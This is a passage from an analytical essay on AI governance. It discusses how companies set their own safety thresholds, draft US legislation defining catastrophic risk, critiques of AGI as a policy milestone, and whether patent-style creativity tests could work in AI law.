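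The other weakness is that the company writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, much as OpenAI's board once decided what counted as AGI. Constantin notes that the American government's pre-release review of Astra was voluntary and was not official clearance. Sanders's office complains that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that no leading company has taken meaningful steps to honour such promises. OpenAI could reply that blocking Astra's abilities was such a step. An outside body with access to the model would be better placed to judge.

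Other lawmakers are shifting their focus from generality to risks. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a draft federal bill, defines "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill also defines "foundation model" and "frontier model", so it still tries to identify a class of especially broad or advanced systems.

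### The case against AGI as a policy goal

Some researchers want governments and laboratories to stop organising their plans around AGI. In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) describe six traps. One is the illusion of consensus, where people use the same term without noticing that they want different things. Another is "generality debt", where researchers put off deciding what a system is for by saying that it will be general. They recommend a variety of specific goals and a larger role for the people the technology affects.

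Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on the term "AGI" in 2019, then spent years negotiating what it would mean. Generality also makes a system harder to evaluate. A hospital can judge a diagnostic program by how many tumours it misses, but no equivalent measure exists for a system intended to do everything.

Even if this criticism is right, a broad goal can still be useful. Researchers who pursued only specific applications might never have trained a model on such a wide range of text, or discovered that predicting the next word produces so many abilities. The criticism applies more strongly to public policy, where officials have to say what they are paying for.

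In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability will cause sudden economic or social effects, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test clearly showed that it worked. They also argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on.

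Later events partly support them. Brockman's claim did not change any law or trigger any contract. AI's effects on employment also depend heavily on adoption. For example, pharmacies must keep their pharmacists.

But some effects require very little adoption. One group of attackers can use a new hacking ability within hours, and one company can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, for example, concerns only one company. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AGI is the wrong milestone, but that doesn't mean policymakers can do without milestones.

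Another reply is that laws often draw sharp lines through gradual changes. A minimum voting age works well because age can be checked against a birth certificate, even though people don't suddenly acquire good political judgement when they turn eighteen. Aguirre's limits on computing power and the EU's thresholds are also easy to check, although the exact numbers are arbitrary. There is no similarly simple way to check whether a system "exceeds people in most domains or tasks".

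### Could creativity be a legal test?

Patent and copyright law already test for something like creativity. To get a patent, an inventor has to show that an invention is new to the world and not obvious to someone skilled in the field, which is close to requiring that it be H-creative. Copyright law in the United States requires much less creativity, but in 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that an alphabetical telephone directory lacked even that small amount.

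Both tests judge a product, so a law that applied special rules to any AI that had produced a patentable invention would catch narrow drug-design programs and might miss a very capable agent that had only done routine office work. AlphaGo's 37th move was also creative, but governments don't need to regulate a program that only plays Go.

A test of the creative process would be worse, because courts would have to decide whether a system had real agency or had created its own explanations, and Deutsch offers no fixed test for this. Judging the value of a system's ideas would also be difficult. People may need years to recognise a good idea, and a safety rule that takes effect years later is of little use. Companies would also have an incentive to say that their systems merely recombine existing ideas.

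Laws can still cover creativity through its results. Automating research, the first trait on the Sanders-Casar list, requires at least some ideas that are new to the AI. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks goes further, because it involves finding flaws that nobody knew about. An evaluator can confirm such a discovery by running the attack on a copy of the system, without deciding whether the model was being creative.
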